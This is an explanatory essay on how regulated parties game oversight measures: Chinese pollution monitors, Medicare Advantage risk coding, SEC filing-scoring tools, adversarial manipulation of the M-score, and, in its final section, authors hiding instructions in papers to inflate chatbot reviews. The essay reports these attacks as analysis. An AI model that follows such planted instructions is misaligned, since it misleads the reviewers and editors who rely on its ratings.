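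Local governments did little to hide these practices. Yang and colleagues found 121 official documents from 72 cities that set out special measures near monitors, such as limits on traffic or coal burning. Satellite heat readings suggested that industrial activity near monitors had become about 10% less likely than in unmonitored areas. The air near monitors also became more humid, which fits reports that cities sprayed water there to keep dust down. The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities with a history of manipulating data and in those whose leaders had good prospects of promotion.

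Here the readings are accurate, and people who live near a monitor do breathe cleaner air, but this is still gaming because the ministry wants to know about the whole city. The remaining distortion is about 3%, much smaller than the quarter that automation removed, although the two studies measured different particles in different ways. Locking the stations would not prevent it, but more monitors or mobile ones would help. Yang and colleagues also recommend that evaluators use satellite data alongside the station readings.

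### Monitors that belong to the polluter

Companies can reach the monitors used to score them more easily than the Xi'an officials could, because the monitors are on company premises. China requires large polluters to measure their chimney emissions and send the readings to the authorities automatically.

*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) checks coal plants' sulphur dioxide readings against data from a NASA satellite. In July 2014 the legal limit for sulphur dioxide at existing coal plants fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous regions. The study uses hourly readings from 256 plants in four provinces. Its satellite comparison includes only 35 plants with few other power stations nearby, and uses the sulphur dioxide measured within 35 kilometres of each.

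Where the limit fell to 200, the plants' monitors showed a drop of 32.5% and satellite data showed a drop of 20.8%. Where it fell to 50, the monitors showed a drop of 51%, but the satellite data showed almost no change. These figures are changes in logarithms, which exaggerate large falls; the 51% is about 40% in ordinary terms. The satellite data did not confirm the readings from the plants that had the most to gain from false ones.

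This is suggestive, but it doesn't prove fraud. The satellite picks up sulphur dioxide from every source in the area, and there were only 35 plants. The contrast also depends on adjustments for season, weather and differences between plants. Before those adjustments, average satellite readings fell by about 19% in the strict regions and 16% elsewhere. Plants in the strict regions also met the new limit only about half the time after the deadline, according to their own monitors, whereas a plant that could choose its readings freely would presumably have chosen ones that passed.

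China Development Brief's *First environmental pollution criminal case cracked down in Beijing* describes a hazardous waste incinerator that was emitting too much sulphur dioxide. A man there told staff to log in to the monitoring equipment as administrator and change the "slope", the multiplier that converts the sensor's signal into a concentration. Lowering the slope reduces every reading in proportion. The equipment sent the false readings to the authorities in real time.

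More recent cases involve the firms that do the measuring. In a penalty decision, *行政处罚决定书* (2026), the Yueyang Ecology and Environment Bureau found that a vehicle-testing company had fitted a small white box inside its exhaust analyser, which altered the results for two vehicles in October 2025. In an order to correct violations, *责令改正违法行为决定书* (2026), the Shenzhen Ecology and Environment Bureau accused a contractor that serviced a wastewater monitor of faking the time of a test meant to check the monitor against real water samples.

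### The rules since 2025

China has responded with more surveillance and heavier penalties. The State Council's *生态环境监测条例* (2025), a regulation on environmental monitoring in force since January 2026, requires companies to film their main monitoring points and link the cameras to the authorities. A company that falsifies data faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, and the managers responsible can be fined too. The regulation also bars officials from falsifying public monitoring data or hinting that someone else should. The ban on hinting seems to fit the case of He Limin, who argued that he had merely acquiesced.

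Criminal liability has also widened. Ji (2026) reported in *“两高”发布修改关于办理环境污染刑事案件适用法律若干问题的解释的决定* that since March 30, 2026, the courts' rules on tampering with automatic monitors at major polluters have covered more pollutants, including particulates, and have made clear that individuals as well as companies can commit the offence. A new environmental code, in force since August 15, expressly bans interfering with sampling, which describes blocking a sampler with cotton much more closely than disrupting a computer does.

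The regulation also bars contractors from taking jobs that create a conflict of interest, but it lets companies hire the firms that monitor them. A contractor that reports unfavorable results may lose the client. The ministry avoided this problem at Chang'an by hiring the operator directly.

Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026) reports that the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said in September 2026 that fraud by monitoring agencies remained a serious problem. The announcement gave no number of cases. The ministry's new campaign requires the agencies to inspect themselves and list the problems they find, and uses spot checks to catch agencies that leave problems out.

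## Medicare Advantage insurers and the published risk formula

American health insurers supply the government's data themselves, which gives them more direct access than the Chinese power companies that keep the government's instruments on their premises. Older Americans can choose between traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, and Medicare Advantage, in which it pays a private insurer a fixed sum for each member and the insurer pays for the care. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare's payments, puts the insurers' membership at 34.9 million in 2025, more than half of those eligible, in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). It expects the government to pay them $615 billion in 2026.

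If Medicare paid insurers the same sum for every member, they would do best by avoiding sick people. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, therefore gives each member a risk score and pays more for a higher one. The score is a prediction of the person's costs relative to the average in traditional Medicare. It depends partly on facts the government already holds, such as age and sex, and partly on diagnoses the insurer reports. CMS publishes the formula, so an insurer can lawfully learn how the score is calculated and also supplies some of the data used to calculate it.

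### From diagnosis to payment

CMS builds the formula by regression, a statistical method that divides the spending of a large group of patients among their characteristics. CMS uses data on people in traditional Medicare to estimate how much each condition adds to a person's costs in the following year. In a MedPAC presentation, *Considerations for implementing Medicare Advantage encounter data in risk adjustment*, Johnson (2026) reports an estimate of $1,727 for diabetes. Dividing this by the national average of $10,402 gives a coefficient of 0.166, which is the weight the formula gives to the diagnosis. An average person scores 1, so a diabetes diagnosis adds 16.6% of an average person's costs to the prediction.

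CMS then uses the score to calculate what it pays the insurer. Each insurer submits a bid, which estimates its cost of providing Medicare's standard benefits. CMS compares the bid with a benchmark. To set the benchmark, it derives a figure from traditional Medicare's spending in the same county and multiplies it by the average score of the insurer's members. If the bid is lower than the benchmark, as it nearly always is, the insurer receives the bid plus a share of the difference, called the rebate. The rebate pays mainly for extra benefits, such as dental care and lower charges for members.

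payment = bid + rebate percentage × (risk score × benchmark − bid)

In Johnson's example, the insurer bids $900 a month per member, the benchmark is $1,000 and the rebate percentage is 65%. The members score 1.100. CMS cuts every Medicare Advantage score by 5.9% to offset the insurers' more thorough recording of diagnoses, which leaves 1.035. The adjusted benchmark is $1,035, or $135 above the bid, and 65% of $135 is $87.75. The insurer receives $987.75, or about $988. (A later slide misprints the total as $998.)

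Suppose the same people would have scored 1.000 in traditional Medicare, and the insurer reached 1.100 by recording more diagnoses. Without the extra diagnoses, its score after the 5.9% cut would have been 0.941 and its payment $926.65. The extra coding therefore earns it about $61 per member per month. For an insurer with a million members, that is $733 million a year.

A single added diagnosis can substantially raise an insurer's payment for a member. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a brief from a health policy research organisation, gives the example of a hypothetical 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His insurer gets $12,000 a year for an average member and $10,943 for him. If a reviewer finds in his medical records that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, the insurer gets $12,911 for him, or 18% more.

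### Why true diagnoses can still cost too much

The man in KFF's example is obese, so his insurer reported the diagnosis truthfully. Medicare overpays because it fitted the formula to patients in traditional Medicare, whose doctors record fewer diagnoses. Traditional Medicare pays doctors mostly by procedure, so they have little reason to list every condition a patient has.

Suppose that six of ten people in traditional Medicare cost $8,000 a year each, and the other four cost $10,000 each because they have a condition that adds $2,000. Together they cost $88,000. Their doctors record the condition for only two of the four. The two with a record cost $10,000 each, while the eight without one cost $8,500 on average, because two of them also have the condition. A formula fitted to these data pays $8,500 per person plus $1,500 for each recorded case, which adds up to the actual cost of $88,000.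 An insurer then enrolls ten identical people and records all four cases. The formula pays it $91,000, which is 3.4% too much, even though every diagnosis is true.

MedPAC calls the tendency to record more diagnoses for the same people "coding intensity". An insurer that searches for diagnoses only to raise its scores is gaming the formula, since its members are no sicker than before, but it may be acting legally. The search can also help patients if it finds an illness that a doctor then treats.

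### Where the extra diagnoses come from

Medicare accepts a diagnosis only if it comes from a hospital stay, an outpatient visit or a face-to-face consultation and the medical record supports it. Within those rules, insurers have tools that doctors in traditional Medicare lack or seldom use.

In a chart review, the insurer's staff or contractors read medical records to look for conditions that the doctor left off the claim. MedPAC found 9 million conditions in the 2022 data that appeared in a chart review but not in any record of a visit or hospital stay that year. These conditions added about $24 billion to payments for 2023. Some insurers and their suppliers use AI to pick out the charts most likely to bring in money. Several lawsuits allege that insurers use the reviews to add diagnoses but not to withdraw ones that turn out to be wrong.

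Health risk assessments are questionnaires or check-ups, some of them carried out in the member's home by someone the insurer sends. Conditions that appeared only in these assessments added $15 billion in 2023. About 80% of that money came from assessments at ordinary annual check-ups, although it is home visits that have a bad reputation. Some assessments rely on what patients say about their own health, so they can record illnesses that ended years ago. Chart reviews and assessments together added about $34 billion, with some diagnoses presumably coming from both, and MedPAC attributes about half of all coding intensity to them.

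Insurers also work through doctors. Some pay physicians to fill in forms that list suspected diagnoses, and some buy physician practices. According to a working paper cited by MedPAC, the risk scores of patients whose doctor joined a corporate primary care practice rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five. These patients did not use more care, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise, although patients who had really become that much sicker would probably have taken more medicine.

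Other diagnoses are wrong. The health department's inspector general audited diagnoses in categories it considered high-risk, in at least 30 contracts, and found that medical records did not support 70% of them. In one category, acute strokes that a doctor had recorded at a single visit and no hospital had treated, the error rate was 96%. The inspectors concluded that the right entry was generally "history of stroke", which earns the insurer nothing. These rates are a poor guide to errors in ordinary diagnoses, because the audits targeted high-risk ones.

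Laboratory tests provide a more independent check on the diagnoses insurers report. In one study that MedPAC cites, tests and medical records showed that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common among Medicare Advantage members than in traditional Medicare. Another study found that insurers reported obesity 96% more often and moderate kidney disease 56% more often than traditional Medicare did in the data used to set payments. Some of that gap must arise because doctors in traditional Medicare leave out real cases. Diabetes, however, was actually more common among Medicare Advantage members.

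### What it costs

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion (14%) more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. About $57 billion of this comes from favourable selection rather than from the data that insurers submit. The people who join these plans tend to cost less than others with the same score, perhaps because they are less inclined to see a doctor. MedPAC measures this mainly from what people cost in traditional Medicare before they switched, which an insurer's coding cannot affect. Coding accounts for $22 billion, and other features of the payment system reduce the total by about $3 billion.

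To estimate the effect of coding, MedPAC compares the insurers' members with people in traditional Medicare who match them on age, sex, whether they live in an institution, and whether they qualify for Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. It attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. For 2026 it projects a difference of 10%, which the 5.9% cut reduces to about 4%.

According to a MedPAC (2026) conference presentation, the method's main limitation is that it attributes higher scores to coding and never to worse health. The estimate is therefore too high if the insurers' members are sicker than their counterparts and too low if they are healthier. MedPAC found that adding more characteristics to the comparison made little difference. Its projections have been less stable. In March 2025 it projected a difference of 16.4% for that year, but a year later it lowered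 the figure to 12.5% using newer data.

### The insurers' objections

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, has argued that the government rejects MedPAC's figures. Its *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) points out that CMS studies coding differences every year, could cut scores by more than the 5.9% minimum, and concluded that the minimum was sufficient for 2026.

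*MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, relies on a newer study by Medicare officials that found a remaining coding effect of only 1.5% to 2%. The memo contrasts this with an earlier MedPAC figure of 10%. It also cites an industry report that a change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayments for 2024, although the programme had not changed.

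The officials' study is *An updated analysis of coding pattern differences in Medicare Advantage* (2026), by Albanese, Aramanda and colleagues. According to KFF, its result is not directly comparable with MedPAC's because the two estimates are for different years. The officials used 2022 data to estimate what the coding effect would have been under Version 28, a revised formula that CMS phased in between 2024 and 2026. Under the formula in force in 2022, the effect was about 10%. MedPAC's 4% estimate is for 2026, after insurers have had four more years to find diagnoses.

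The two estimates hardly conflict. In MedPAC's latest data, the coding difference grows by about 0.7 percentage points a year. After four years at that rate, the officials' 1.5% to 2% would become 4.3% to 4.8%, slightly above MedPAC's projection. Buck's contrast with 10% mostly reflects the change of formula. AHIP's argument also looks weaker than it did in 2025, because even by the officials' low estimate, the 5.9% cut does not remove all of the coding difference.

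The complaint about changing methods is more persuasive, at least against the $76 billion total. The coding estimate is better supported, because MedPAC lists three recent studies that used other approaches or data, and all three found slightly more coding than MedPAC did.

### Fitting the formula on other people's patients

An insurer can raise its own members' scores with false diagnoses, but it cannot change the formula's coefficients, such as the 0.166 for diabetes, because CMS fits them to data from traditional Medicare. In the factory example, the owner of the bad factory could shift the cut-off only because the inspectorate refitted its tool on the owner's returns. CMS does not fit its formula to insurers' data, so their false diagnoses are input manipulation, not training-data poisoning.

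The protection depends on fitting the formula to one group of people and applying it to another, which causes the overpayment to the insurer in the ten-person example and also leaves room for favourable selection. CMS has been developing a version that it would fit to the insurers' own records, which would remove the protection.

Other parties can still affect the data when insurers are kept out of it. Traditional Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, products that doctors apply to wounds, rose from about $1 billion in 2021 to more than $10 billion in 2024. CMS fitted its proposed 2027 formula to 2024 spending. In a letter to the agency, MedPAC (2026) supported the update but warned that the surge could distort payments, because the new formula gave less weight to many conditions unrelated to skin. CMS did not adopt the updated formula for 2027.

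### One cut for every insurer

CMS has reduced Medicare Advantage risk scores since 2010, by 3.41% at first and by 5.9% since 2018. It has never exceeded the minimum reduction set by law. MedPAC calculates that a 9.3% reduction would be needed to remove the whole average effect in 2026.

Even a cut of the right average size would be wrong for most insurers. In 2024 about half of them, with 16% of the members, recorded so few extra diagnoses that the cut left them underpaid for their members' risk. Eight others had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare's. The ten largest insurers' scores ranged from about 8% below to about 20% above.

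MedPAC illustrates the effect on competition with two insurers that cover the same people at the same cost of $900 a month. One records enough diagnoses for an average score of 0.97, and the other reaches 1.03. The first gets a rebate of $15 per member and the second gets $52, so the second can offer better benefits and attract more members. A third insurer, with a score of 0.97 and the highest quality rating, gets a quality bonus but still receives only $49. According to the trade outlet HMP Global Learning Network, MedPAC commissioner Scott Sarran said that the system "creates irresistible incentives to play the game".

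The flat cut recovers money but barely weakens those incentives, because an insurer keeps about 94% of every point it adds to its scores. MedPAC has described an alternative in which CMS would sort contracts into high, medium and low coders and cut the high coders' scores most.

### Removing the diagnoses that are easy to inflate

In Version 28, CMS removed angina, a kind of chest pain, from the formula. Insurers had been recording it much more often than doctors in traditional Medicare did, and the fifth of contracts that coded most heavily recorded it 2.5 times as often. Insurers had also reported less uncomplicated diabetes than traditional Medicare did and far more diabetes with complications, which used to pay more. CMS also gave all three diabetes categories the same coefficient, so an insurer now gains nothing by moving a patient from one to another.

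MedPAC estimates that insurers' 2024 scores were about 18% too high under the old formula and about 9% too high under Version 28. Insurers whose scores were more than 25% above traditional Medicare's level under the old formula came down by an average of 23 percentage points, while those at or slightly below that level came down by less than 2. A flat cut could not have targeted the heaviest coders in this way. The drawback is that the new formula is less precise and no longer raises payments for diabetics whose complications are real and expensive.

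It is unclear how long the improvement will last. MedPAC has data on Version 28 only for 2024, its first year. Like any periodic reconfiguration, Version 28 helps only until insurers learn the new formula, and companies already sell training and AI software for coding under it. Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, note that insurers adapted after the flat cut reached 5.9% in 2018. MedPAC's estimate of the coding effect that remained after the cut rose from about 4% in 2019 to 10% in 2022.

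CMS has also finalised a rule for 2027 that excludes diagnoses from a chart review unless the insurer links the review to a particular visit or hospital stay. CMS expects this to lower payments by 1.5%. MedPAC supports the rule but expects a much smaller effect. It found that for 80% of the unlinked reviews in the 2023 data, the insurer had also reported a visit by the same patient on the same dates, so the insurer can add the link. The rule doesn't affect linked reviews, which already supply about two-thirds of the diagnoses that chart reviews add, by KFF's count.

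### Auditing the records

None of these measures tests whether a particular diagnosis is true. For that, CMS audits a sample of an insurer's members after it has paid, compares the reported diagnoses with the medical records, and demands money back for those the records don't support.

Audits have been rare and have cost the insurers little. For payments made in 2007, CMS audited 37 contracts, found overpayment rates well above 10% in most of them, and recovered $13.7 million. It did no audits for the next three years. For 2011 to 2013, journalists obtained preliminary results of 90 audits, 71 of which had found net overpayments.

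The recoveries were small because CMS claimed money back only for the members in the sample. Suppose auditors check 200 of a plan's 50,000 members and find that Medicare overpaid by an average of $1,000 each. The insurer returns $200,000 and, if the sample is representative, keeps almost $50 million in overpayments. Because insurers lose so little when they are caught, the audits hardly deter them.

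A 2023 CMS rule would have fixed this for payments from 2018 onwards by letting the agency extrapolate from the sample to a larger group of members. It also dropped an allowance CMS had announced in 2012 for errors in traditional Medicare's own records. The argument for the allowance is that the data behind the formula also contain unsupported diagnoses, which lower its coefficients, so an insurer that must prove every diagnosis would be paid too little for the genuine ones.

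Humana, one of the largest insurers, sued. In September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule because CMS had changed its justification between the proposed and final versions and had not properly weighed the costs to insurers that had relied on the earlier policy. CMS could correct these procedural faults in a new rule. As of March 2026, according to MedPAC, the agency had filed a notice of appeal but had not proposed a replacement, and how much it could recover remained uncertain.

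CMS has been widening the audits. In May 2025 it announced that it would audit all contracts and take larger samples. It selected 58 contracts for payment year 2018 and 355 for 2019. The 2019 audits cover only the tenth of each contract's members for whom a CMS model predicts the largest corrections. That model is also a scoring tool, and insurers have a strong incentive to work out how it selects members.

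Much of the $22 billion would remain even if audits improved, because a true diagnosis raises the payment and passes the audit even when a doctor in traditional Medicare would not have bothered to write it down. The medical record is also not fully independent of the insurer, which may own the practice where the doctor wrote it.

### Ranking insurers by their willingness to game

An overseer with limited staff has to choose which insurers to audit first. Picking those that report the most diagnoses would punish insurers whose members really are sick. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to distinguish these insurers from those that exaggerate their members' diagnoses.

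They assume that each insurer weighs the money from reporting more diagnoses against the cost of departing from the truth, such as the trouble of producing evidence or the risk of a penalty. A number called the gaming deterrence parameter, λ, measures how heavily that cost weighs on the insurer. A low λ means that it games readily. In their simplest example, the insurer chooses the reported rate that maximises

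reported rate − λ × (reported rate − true rate)²

An insurer's best choice is to report the true rate plus 1/(2λ). Insurer A has a true disease rate of 5% and a λ of 10, so it reports 10%. Insurer B has sicker members, with a true rate of 12%, and a λ of 30, so it reports about 13.7%. A exaggerates by three times as many percentage points as B, even though it reports a lower rate.

The overseer sees only the 10% and the 13.7%. Chang and colleagues prove that this is not enough to calculate either insurer's λ, because the true rates are unknown. The overseer can still rank the insurers by comparing what each would have reported about the same people. If B had covered A's members, it would have reported 6.7% where A reported 10%, so A is the worse offender. To estimate this from real data, the overseer can fit a statistical model of how likely each insurer is to report the diagnosis for a person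 with given characteristics, then use it to predict what a different insurer would have reported for that person. Medical studies use a similar method to estimate how a patient would have done on another drug.

In simulations with 20 invented insurers whose members differed greatly in health, an overseer who audited the top seven on the method's list would have caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average. A conventional detector of unusual data would have caught 52%, and picking seven at random would have caught 35%. Ranking by reported diagnoses alone did worse than chance under similar conditions. When the insurers' members were alike, the method did no better than the conventional detector.

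The simulated data met the method's assumptions by design, but data from real insurers may not. The model requires accurate data on every characteristic that affects both a person's health and their choice of insurer. Past diagnoses are an obvious candidate, but the insurer reported those too, so they may be inaccurate. The method also counts every difference between insurers as gaming, so it would wrongly identify an insurer as gaming the formula if its doctors were better at detecting disease.

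Because insurers' claims data are hard to obtain, Chang and colleagues tested the method on 37,893 people in traditional Medicare, treating each state as if it were an insurer. They ranked the states by how readily providers there diagnosed uncomplicated diabetes. They had suspected that for-profit providers drive false coding, and the ranking correlated weakly with measures of how many of a state's providers were for-profit. The strongest of these correlations was 0.29 (p = 0.036). However, they had compared the ranking with 104 statistics, and about five of those would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The result is therefore very weak evidence that the method works.

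Two studies estimate the effects of coding at individual insurers. Curto, Politzer and colleagues (2025), in *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage*, adjusted for differences in members' health and found that coding had inflated scores by 3.4% to 12.7% at the eight largest insurers in 2014. Kronick, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage*, covered 193 insurers. They estimated the extra payments at $33 billion for 2021, according to Becker's, in *Medicare Advantage coding differences drove $33B in extra payments*. CMS could use estimates like these to find where the most money is at stake, but someone would still have to read the patients' records to distinguish thorough insurers from dishonest ones.

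## Documents written for machine readers

Medicare's insurers submit diagnosis codes, but other regulated parties must describe themselves in prose. Investment advisers in the United States file a disclosure form called Form ADV with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It asks about their business, clients, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary record, and many of the answers are free text. In 2018 the SEC oversaw more than 13,200 advisers. To decide which to examine most closely, it built a scoring tool that reads the forms and predicts which advisers may be breaking the law.

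### How the SEC's tool reads a form

The tool works in three steps, described by Engstrom and Ho in 2020. Software first extracts the text from the PDF and splits it into answers to particular questions. A second program groups the documents by topic and looks for unusual ones. One method for this counts words and ignores their order, so "John bought stocks. Mary bought stocks" becomes "bought" twice, "stocks" twice and each name once. The third step rates each adviser as high, medium or low risk using a random forest, a model that takes the most common rating from many decision trees.

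The SEC trains the third step on past forms that it can link to referrals to its enforcement division. A referral is a weak label because it records only that someone at the SEC suspected an adviser, and an adviser whose fraud nobody noticed presumably counts as clean. The tool may therefore learn to find the kinds of adviser that the staff already pursue. The tax authorities have corrected for this problem with random audits, but the SEC has no comparable data.

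The tool sends SEC staff the names of high-risk advisers, along with the weight it gave to each feature of the form. In 2020 the staff could choose whether to use the tool, and a "high risk" rating alone often did not persuade them. They wanted to know which section of the form had triggered the rating, and why. This led the SEC's technologists to make the model easier to explain. The same explanations would be valuable to an adviser that hired someone from the SEC, as KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB.

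The SEC also looks for insider trading by using software to read the announcements that companies must make about important events, such as a takeover or a chief executive's departure. One program sorts the announcements by type, and another flags those that may deserve an investigation. If an analyst agrees, the SEC asks brokers for records of who traded the stock. Changing the announcement's wording would do little to help a suspected trader, because the evidence comes from the brokers. The brokers' data can also be wrong. Citigroup paid a $7 million fine in 2016 after sending the SEC 2,382 faulty responses over 15 years, which it blamed on a coding error.

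### Working out the rule from outside

An adviser without a source inside the SEC would have to infer what the tool looks for. The obvious clue is whether examiners visit, but that is weak evidence about any one form. Suppose the tool rates 100 of 1,000 advisers as high risk, and the SEC examines half of those and a tenth of the other 900. That makes 50 examinations of high-risk advisers and 90 of the rest, so an examined adviser has only a 36% chance of being in the high-risk group. Even an adviser in that group can't tell which sentence in its form led to the rating.

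A large firm could do better by pooling the experience of many advisers. It could also collect the public forms of advisers that the SEC later took to court, and train its own imitation of the scoring tool to tell those forms from others. It could then test drafts of its own form on that model. Engstrom and Ho raise this risk for major investment banks but don't report that any bank has done it.

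Even a good imitation would have limits. An adviser can reword its description of a conflict of interest, but it files a false form if it leaves out a disciplinary case. The SEC's model also uses what staff have learned from interviews and site visits, which an adviser cannot rewrite.

### Companies that avoid listed words

The best evidence that firms adjust their prose for software comes from the annual and quarterly reports of listed companies. The software belongs mostly to investors, who have no legal authority over the companies but can sell their shares. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied 324,607 of these reports, filed between 2004 and 2016.

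To find out which companies had machine readers, the researchers used the SEC's log of every download from its website. They classed an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in one day, and they also counted web crawlers. For each new report, they averaged the machine downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters to estimate its likely machine readership. A download doesn't prove that a machine read the filing, but half of the ten heaviest downloaders were hedge funds known for trading by computer. Machine downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads.

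Next, they needed an event that changed what the machines looked for. Programs that measure the tone of a text often count its negative words. For years the usual list was a general psychological dictionary from Harvard, which worked badly for company reports because almost three-quarters of its negative words, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list made for financial documents, and it became the leading list for such programs.

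If companies write for machines, those with many machine readers should have started avoiding words on the new finance list after 2011, without a similar fall in their use of the Harvard words. Cao and colleagues found this pattern. After 2011, a rise of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads went with a further drop of 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points in the share of words on the finance list. These words made up 1.63% of the average report, so the drop is about one word per thousand, compared with an average of about 16. The use of Harvard words did not fall, and may have risen slightly.

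The timing makes other explanations less likely. Until 2011, the gap between the two measures of tone moved in parallel for the third of filings expected to have the most machine readers and the third expected to have the fewest. After that, the two groups diverged. The result held when Cao and colleagues adjusted for restructurings, corrected accounts and forced departures of chief executives, so it is unlikely to be explained by companies having less bad news to report as they recovered from the financial crisis. Some companies may have reacted early, because a draft of the word list had been online since 2009, but that would make the 2011 divergence less sharp rather than cause it.

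A second test used BERT, a language-processing model that Google released in 2018. BERT takes account of whole sentences, so avoiding particular words affects its results less. But Google published the model, so a company could run drafts through its own copy. After 2018, companies whose investors had more AI expertise cut their share of negative sentences, as classed by a financial version of BERT, relative to other companies.

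### Style or deception

Cao and colleagues measured word choice, not truthfulness. A company can avoid the word "declined" and still tell investors that its sales fell. The words that became rarer after 2011 include "restatement", "misstatement", "alleged" and "omitted", which would be more serious if companies had stopped mentioning the events behind them. The slight rise in Harvard words suggests that managers often changed their style by swapping one negative word for another.

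Companies about to raise a lot of money from outside investors had something to gain from avoiding the listed words, and they did so more than others. Companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits avoided them less, perhaps because their managers feared that a court would find a rosy report misleading. This is consistent with managers shading the tone as far as they think is safe, a form of gaming that is probably mostly legal.

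Some adjustments are helpful. Companies with more machine readers also made the tables and numbers in their reports easier for software to extract.

Gaming of this kind can still damage the scoring tool. Cao and colleagues found that the finance list predicted share returns less well after 2011, as one would expect if companies had learned to avoid its words. But they point out that published methods for predicting returns often become less accurate anyway, because investors start to trade on them.

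The word list was public, which gave the companies an advantage that investment advisers lack. The SEC's tool learns its own weights, and the agency does not disclose them. The study therefore shows that firms will adapt their filings to a rule they know, but it is weaker evidence that they can work out a hidden one.

### Raising earnings while lowering a fraud score

Numbers are harder to adjust than words, because the accounts have to add up. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff, Kukla and colleagues (2025) used a computer to test how far a dishonest company in financial trouble could raise its reported earnings per share, to attract investors, while lowering its M-score. The M-score is a published measure of how likely a company is to have manipulated its earnings. It is a weighted sum of eight ratios, and a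 result above −1.78 suggests manipulation.

These two goals conflict. Take a company with $100 million in sales, $100 million in assets, $10 million in unpaid customer bills and a profit of $5 million, all unchanged from the year before. With plausible values for the other items, its M-score is about −2.5. If the company then invents $7 million of sales and records them as unpaid bills, its profit rises to $12 million, but its M-score also rises, to about −1.65. The score goes up when unpaid customer bills grow faster than sales and when profits bring in no cash.

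The company can hide some of this by relabelling its costs. If it books $5 million of production costs as administrative costs, the profit stays at $12 million and the M-score drops to about −1.74. That is still too high, so the company would need to combine several such tricks. Raff and colleagues worked with accountants and a lawyer to list these tricks, all of them illegal, based on real frauds.

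Their program searches for a combination that achieves both goals. Standard attack methods failed because they made progress on whichever goal was easier, usually earnings, while the other got worse. The new method checks at each step which goal is further behind and gives it the most weight. It also compresses large changes so that a big jump in earnings cannot outweigh a small change in the M-score.

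Raff and colleagues ran the program on 979 yearly reports from 402 companies with confirmed accounting fraud. When it could change each item by at most 5%, it achieved both goals in 49% of the reports. It succeeded in 66% with a 20% limit and in 64% with a 40% limit. The best of the standard methods never exceeded 13%.

According to the abstract, companies could inflate their earnings by 100% to 200% in about half of cases. The averages in the results are much lower, at 33% to 58%. These figures are the change divided by the midpoint of the old and new values. For an already profitable company, 58% means that earnings rose by about 81%, which would still be an enormous fraud.

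The experiment also defined success loosely, as any rise in earnings combined with any fall in the M-score. A company whose score dropped from −1.0 to −1.1 would count as a success, although the formula would still flag it. A company that began at −2.5 could let its score rise a good deal without reaching the threshold, but the experiment would count that as a failure.

### What stands between the simulation and a real filing

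The program that simulates the attacker has the exact scoring formula, which is public. To test how much this matters, Raff and colleagues checked the doctored accounts against a second published fraud score that the program had not targeted. The program met its two original goals and also evaded the second score in only 27% to 37% of the years, a little over half its success rate on the two goals alone. When it could target the second score as well, it achieved all three goals in 43% to 63% of the years. An overseer could therefore catch some attacks with a second formula if it kept that formula secret.

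A real company would face other obstacles. The program adjusts several years of a company's accounts at once, but a real company cannot quietly change reports it has already filed. The company would also need an accountant with unusual programming skills. Most importantly, the accounts are not the only evidence. Raff and colleagues say that their method does not help a company get past its auditors, who might ask the supposed customers whether they owe the money. Journalists also uncover frauds, and executives must answer investors' questions in person.

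One simplification, however, leaves fewer places to hide a change than a real company would have, because the program treats some items as single numbers that real accounts break down further. Raff and colleagues also regard it as fairly good news that a third or more of the attacks fail, since attacks on image-recognition systems usually succeed far more often. They attribute the difference to the small number of ratios in the formula, which gives an attacker less to work with. This counts against the advice, listed by Engstrom and colleagues, to make a tool more complex so that it is harder to game. Added complexity can give a party that knows the rule more to work with, even if it may hinder one that has to guess.

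### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can score a document without a word list or a formula. The overseer writes instructions, attaches the document and asks for a rating. The model receives all of this as text, and it may follow an instruction that the document's author has inserted. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The author can also format the instruction so that people don't see it on the page but software still reads it.

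Hiding an instruction in a document is an unusually easy form of input manipulation. The party only has to guess that a language model will process the document. It doesn't have to know what the tool measures or falsify any facts about itself. By comparison, KPMG needed a stolen list, and the company in Raff's simulation needed the formula.

The first well-known cases came from science. Journals and conferences ask researchers to review each other's papers, and some reviewers hand the job to a chatbot. In June 2025, several papers in a large public archive were found to contain hidden instructions meant to win a favourable review from a chatbot. Keuper (2025) notes in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* that some commentators saw this as self-defence against reviewers who don't read the papers themselves.

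It was unclear whether the hidden instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a small test in which researchers added one of the real instructions to two papers and had GPT-4o review them five times. The papers had already averaged 8.3 and 8 without the instruction, which left little room for improvement. The model also kept listing weaknesses, although the instruction told it not to. Keuper ran a larger test with 1,000 reviews of papers submitted to a 2024 AI conference. Simple instructions pushed the acceptance rate as high as 100%, but many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers even without them, which would be a bigger problem for an overseer than hidden text.

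The effect was often large when scores had room to rise. *SafeReview* (2026) found that hidden instructions raised the average rating from 5.72 to 7.33, enough to get a bad paper accepted. The results depended heavily on the model, with ratings from one Google model rising by 4.26 points and those from a system built for reviewing papers changing by only 0.31.

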